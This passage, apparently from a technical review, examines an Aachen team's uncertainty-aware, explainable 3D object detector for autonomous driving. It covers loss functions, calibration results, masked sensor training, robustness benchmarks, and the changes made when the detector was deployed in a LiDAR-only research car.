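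Grad-CAM is also the only competing method not based on attention. The team left out D-RISE, which masks random parts of the input, because it would take too long with six cameras and a LiDAR. At 3,000 masks per frame and 25 milliseconds per mask, the full validation set of about 6,000 frames would take more than five days on one graphics card, but a sample of 100 frames would take about two hours, or somewhat longer with a slower detector. Aranjuelo and colleagues report that another partner, the University of Wuppertal, had already adapted D-RISE to a 3D detector with several cameras, but not to LiDAR.

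Finally, the test scores all objects and all properties together, so it can't confirm that the map shows why the detector placed one pedestrian at 24.8 metres.

### Teaching the detector to state its error

The team added a small sub-network that predicts how far off each box might be. For the box's centre it outputs $u = \log \sigma^2$ for each coordinate, where $\sigma$ is the expected error. Training minimises

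$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \{x,y,z\}}\Big((\hat x_i - x_i)^2 e^{-u_i} + u_i\Big)$$

Suppose the predicted distance to the pedestrian is 0.4 metres off. If the network predicts $\sigma = 0.1$, that coordinate's loss is 5.70, because the predicted uncertainty is far too small for the error. If it predicts $\sigma = 2$, the first term is almost zero, but the second brings the loss to 0.71. The loss is lowest, at −0.42, when $\sigma$ equals the actual error of 0.4. The actual error isn't available when the network predicts $\sigma$, so over many examples the network learns which kinds of object tend to produce large errors.

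Headings need a different formula, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction. The team used a von Mises distribution, a bell curve wrapped around a circle, following *Uncertainty-Aware Voxel based 3D Object Detection and Tracking with von-Mises Loss* (2020). Apart from a stabilising term, the standard loss is

$$L_\theta = \log I_0(\kappa) - \kappa \cos(\hat\theta - \theta)$$

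A larger $\kappa$ means a more certain heading, and $I_0$ is a Bessel function that makes the probabilities add up to one. The Aachen paper prints the second term as $\kappa[1 - \cos(\hat\theta - \theta)]$, with a plus sign. Taken literally, that loss would always fall as $\kappa$ shrinks, even for a perfect heading. The two versions agree if $I_0$ stands for the scaled Bessel function that many software libraries provide, so the difference is probably notational. Anyone who re-implements the loss from the paper should check which function is meant.

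### From 11.6 to 1.0

Next, the team calibrated the outputs. Detection calibration error compares the confidence scores with how often the detections are right. In its simplest form, it sorts the $N$ detections into groups by score and averages the gaps:

$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{precision}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

If a group of 100 detections has an average score of 0.80 but only 68 are real, its gap is 12 percentage points. The detector's error before calibration was 11.601, apparently in percentage points too. The team tried two corrections to the raw score $z$, which a function $\sigma(\cdot)$ turns into a probability:

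$$p = \sigma(z/T) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p = \sigma(az + b)$$

The first, temperature scaling, can only move all the scores towards 0.5 or all of them away from it. With $T = 2$, a pedestrian score of 0.82 becomes 0.68. The second, Platt scaling, can also shift all the scores up or down. Temperature scaling lowered the error to 1.597, and Platt scaling lowered it to 1.018. Neither changed the detector's accuracy.

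The results for the boxes are less impressive. The team measured whether intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time do so, and repeated this for other percentages. The resulting miscalibration area fell from 1.187 to 0.781 for position, but only from 7.322 to 6.734 for heading. One possible reason is that detectors sometimes get a heading backwards, and a single bell curve can't describe errors that cluster around both 0 and 180 degrees, whatever the temperature.

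All these figures come from one dataset, nuScenes. The team fitted the corrections on 30% of its validation set and evaluated them on the other 70%, which comes from the same sensors. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which Beemelmanns and Eckstein wrote with other colleagues, found that standard corrections of this type fail to adapt when conditions change. The 1.018 therefore applies only to familiar conditions. It also covers only detections that scored at least 0.3, so it doesn't account for missed pedestrians.

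The predicted $\sigma$ has a similar limit. The network learns it from errors in the training data, so it can be too small on an unfamiliar scene. The Aachen institute had already worked on this problem for occupancy prediction. Its method, OCCUQ, which Aranjuelo and colleagues describe, records the network's typical internal features and raises the uncertainty when new features look unusual. The detector in the 2026 paper doesn't include OCCUQ.

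### Training with missing sensors

To make the detector robust, the team used masked training, which withholds whole sensors, as Yan and colleagues had done. The detector trained with LiDAR alone a quarter of the time, with cameras alone another quarter, and with both for the remaining half.

The team measured the effect on MultiCorrupt, its own benchmark, which damages nuScenes data in ten ways, such as fog, snow, missing cameras and badly aligned sensors, at three levels of severity. The score for each kind of damage $c$ is relative to the detector BEVFusion:

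$$\text{RRA}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{3}\text{NDS}_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{3}\text{NDS}^{\text{BEVFusion}}_{c,s}} - 1$$

If BEVFusion scores 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 in three levels of fog, and another detector scores 0.64, 0.55 and 0.45, the totals are 1.50 and 1.64, so the second detector gets 9.3% because its total is that much higher. With masked training, CMT's average over the ten kinds of damage rose from 0.932% to 7.161%, and it improved on every kind. With missing cameras, it went from 6.9% below BEVFusion to 2.0% above. In bright light, darkness and motion blur, it got closer to BEVFusion but stayed slightly below.

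Beemelmanns and colleagues applied masked training to six detectors. Four improved, TransFusion got slightly worse, and BEVFusion performed 5.5% worse than its normally trained version. A team that adopts the method for a different detector therefore has to test it again.

The paper somewhat overstates what is new. Masked training was already part of Yan and colleagues' published detector, so the 0.932 is that detector's result with this standard step left out. The 7.161 also appears in Aranjuelo and colleagues' July 2025 comparison of existing detectors, and the two papers' values match for each of the ten kinds of damage. The 7.161 is therefore probably the result for the ordinary CMT without the added uncertainty sub-network, although a small sub-network is unlikely to change robustness much.

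CMT isn't the most robust detector tested, either. MEFormer was more robust, scoring 7.391 in the 2025 table. *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (2024) presents MEFormer as a development of CMT that relies less on LiDAR. The Aachen paper calls its own detector the most robust, but its table doesn't include MEFormer.

### What changed on the way into the car

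The explanations are deployed in a research car called karl. A dashboard screen shows the detected objects in 3D with their uncertainty, the attention map, the system state, and the model and data cards, and it updates while the car drives.

The detector behind the screen differs from the tested one in almost every respect that could affect an explanation:

| | Experiment on nuScenes | Research car |
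|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One LiDAR, six cameras | Two front-facing LiDARs |
| LiDAR grid | 180 × 180 cells | 128 × 128 cells |
| Sensor tokens | 56,400 | 16,384 |
| Training data | nuScenes | Fine-tuned on the team's own recordings |
| Optimisation for speed | None reported | TensorRT, 16-bit numbers |
| Perturbation test | 12.22 and 65.65 | None reported |
| Calibration error | 1.018 | Calibrated, but no figure reported |
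| Robustness score | 7.161 | None reported |
| Accuracy (NDS) | 0.729 | None reported |
| Speed | None reported | 24.4 ms on average |

Beemelmanns and colleagues turned off the camera part for simplicity, because they had limited training data and synchronising and aligning cameras with LiDAR takes a lot of work. The decision is understandable, but it removes much of what made the experiment interesting. Training with missing sensors doesn't help a detector with only one kind of sensor, and the sensor share becomes meaningless because LiDAR gets 100% whatever the detector does. Their project page still lists sensor contributions among the things the screen displays.

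It also removes the redundancy that AIthena had planned for pedestrian detection. On nuScenes, Yan and colleagues' LiDAR-only version scored 0.686, compared with 0.729 for the full detector. The car may do better because its LiDARs have 128 beams each, while the one in nuScenes has 32, but only a measurement could confirm this.

The smaller grid must have either less detail or less range, and so must any attention map drawn on it. The paper doesn't specify which was reduced. If the grid covers the same area as before, each cell widens from 60 to 84 centimetres, and a pedestrian and the edge of a parked van could easily share one. If the cells stayed the same size, the grid reaches only about 38 metres in each direction.

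### What the 24.4 milliseconds include

The average time per scan was 24.4 milliseconds, and 99% of scans took no more than 28.8 milliseconds. This is fast enough for a LiDAR that delivers a scan every 50 or 100 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels 34 centimetres in 24.4 milliseconds.

The paper calls this figure "inference latency" but doesn't specify whether it includes extracting the attention weights, averaging them and drawing the map. The project page repeats the figure without clarifying it. This matters because the fastest ways of computing attention never store the weights.

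Yan and colleagues' published code uses one of these, FlashAttention. Ordinary attention writes every weight to the graphics card's main memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention works through the tokens in small blocks, keeps running totals in a small, fast memory on the chip, and discards each block's weights after using them. The detector gets the same result sooner, but no weights are left to make a map from. TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for speeding up trained networks, can also merge steps so that intermediate values never reach the main memory.

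One option for getting both speed and a map is to go back to ordinary attention. With 900 queries, eight heads and six layers, the car's 16,384 tokens produce about 708 million weights per scan, or 1.4 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The team used an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card that can move about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so writing and reading the weights would take roughly 3 milliseconds. Even if the 24.4 milliseconds don't include this time, the map would probably still be ready before the next scan. On a computer with a fifth of that bandwidth, writing and reading the weights would take 14 milliseconds, or almost 50 for the full version with cameras.

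A cheaper option is to let the detector finish and then recompute the weights only for the objects it found. FlashAttention can return one number per query and head, $L_q$, the logarithm of the total by which it divided the weights. Each weight is then

$$A_j = \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d} - L_q\right)$$

For 20 objects, this means about 16 million weights, or 31 megabytes. The system must also keep the keys $k_j$ from all six layers until the detector has finished, which takes about 50 megabytes. This much memory seems manageable even on a small computer, but somebody has to write and test the extra code, and an error in it would produce a wrong map without affecting the detections.

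### Rounding and smaller computers

The car's detector stores numbers in 16 bits instead of the usual 32. This is probably harmless for the brightest cells in an attention map, which are the ones that matter, because 16 bits give about three significant digits, enough to rank them. Precision gets worse below 1/16,384, which is also the average weight when a query spreads its attention over a 128 by 128 grid. Rounding could therefore change the order of the dimmest cells, so the test that removes low-attention regions first might give a slightly different result.

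Eight-bit numbers, which are common on embedded hardware, would be much riskier. If 256 evenly spaced levels cover the range from 0 to 1, every weight below about 0.002 becomes zero. That cutoff is more than 30 times the average weight, so a large part of the map could go blank, and accuracy tests alone might not reveal the problem. Engineers can avoid this by using a different scale for the weights or by keeping this step at 16 bits, but they have to know that a map depends on this step.

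Rounding also alters the detector, and running it on a smaller computer often requires more drastic changes. Aranjuelo and colleagues consider a high-end server infeasible in a car because of its cost and size, and several networks have to share the car's computer. Sending the data to a cloud server would require a fast, secure and reliable connection at all times. Researchers at the University of Wuppertal therefore redesigned part of PointPillars to use 33% fewer computations and a quarter as many parameters. The new version was slightly more accurate but slightly slower, so counting computations isn't enough to predict speed in a vehicle.

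*How Lightweight Deep Learning Enhances Performance in DPU-Accelerated Autonomous Driving* (2025) illustrates how much a detector can change before it is used in a vehicle. On a small board in a converted children's electric car, the image detector YOLOv3 ran at 2.7 frames per second. A smaller network, YOLOv3-Tiny, reached 67.6 after the team removed some of its channels and stored its numbers with fewer bits. Because the faster detector was a different network, a heat map from YOLOv3 would not have explained the detector used to drive the car. Neither network detects objects in 3D, but the same problem can arise with detectors that do.

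### Testing again after every change

Between the experiment and the drive, the Aachen team changed the sensors, the grid, the training data and the precision. Any one of these changes could alter what the detector relies on. Spieker and colleagues found that even models differing only in their random seeds can rank the evidence quite differently, so the perturbation results from nuScenes can't be assumed to hold for the car.

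Repeating the test would have taken little computing. The team used labelled recordings from its own vehicle for training and calibration. Running both tests on 1,000 labelled frames that the detector hadn't trained on, with ten levels of deletion, would have required 20,000 detector runs, or about eight minutes at 24.4 milliseconds per run. Preparing the test would have taken much longer, but most of the code already existed for nuScenes.

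The same applies to every later update. A developer who retrains the detector with more pedestrians should run the perturbation test again and recalibrate the scores. Comparing the old and new maps on a fixed set of scenes, wherever both versions find the same object, would also help. A large difference would show an engineer where to look, though it wouldn't prove that anything is wrong. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* found that researchers give much less attention to checks before deployment than to monitoring and decision support afterwards.

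### Feasibility was the aim

Beemelmanns and colleagues present the car as a demonstration of feasibility, and it succeeds as one. It shows that a transformer-based 3D detector with an uncertainty estimate can run in a real vehicle at 24.4 milliseconds per scan, alongside a live attention map. They acknowledge that the prototype uses only LiDAR and doesn't yet validate their claims about multi-sensor robustness. A university prototype can't reasonably be expected to meet the standards of a mass-produced vehicle.

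The abstract is less precise. It describes faithful maps, improved robustness and well-calibrated uncertainty, then reports that the team deployed "these Trustworthy AI elements" in a vehicle. A reader could easily conclude that the car has all three properties, but the team shows only that it runs the same kind of software that had them on nuScenes.

The paper also contains no user study. The screen is meant for a human operator, but the team doesn't report whether an operator understood it, noticed an error sooner because of it, or looked at it while the car was moving. The paper also doesn't describe any component that slows the car when the uncertainty rises. As presented, the module is a monitoring display and does not yet meet AIthena's goal of pedestrian detection in the safety-critical path.

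The team plans to add the cameras to the vehicle version and to try a language model that would let people ask the interface questions. In June 2026, Beemelmanns and colleagues still described the prototype as LiDAR-only on their project page. AIthena has published a final evaluation of its use cases, including perception, and considers its methods ready to contribute to future deployments. The most useful next result for this module would be the same two perturbation curves, measured on the detector in the car.
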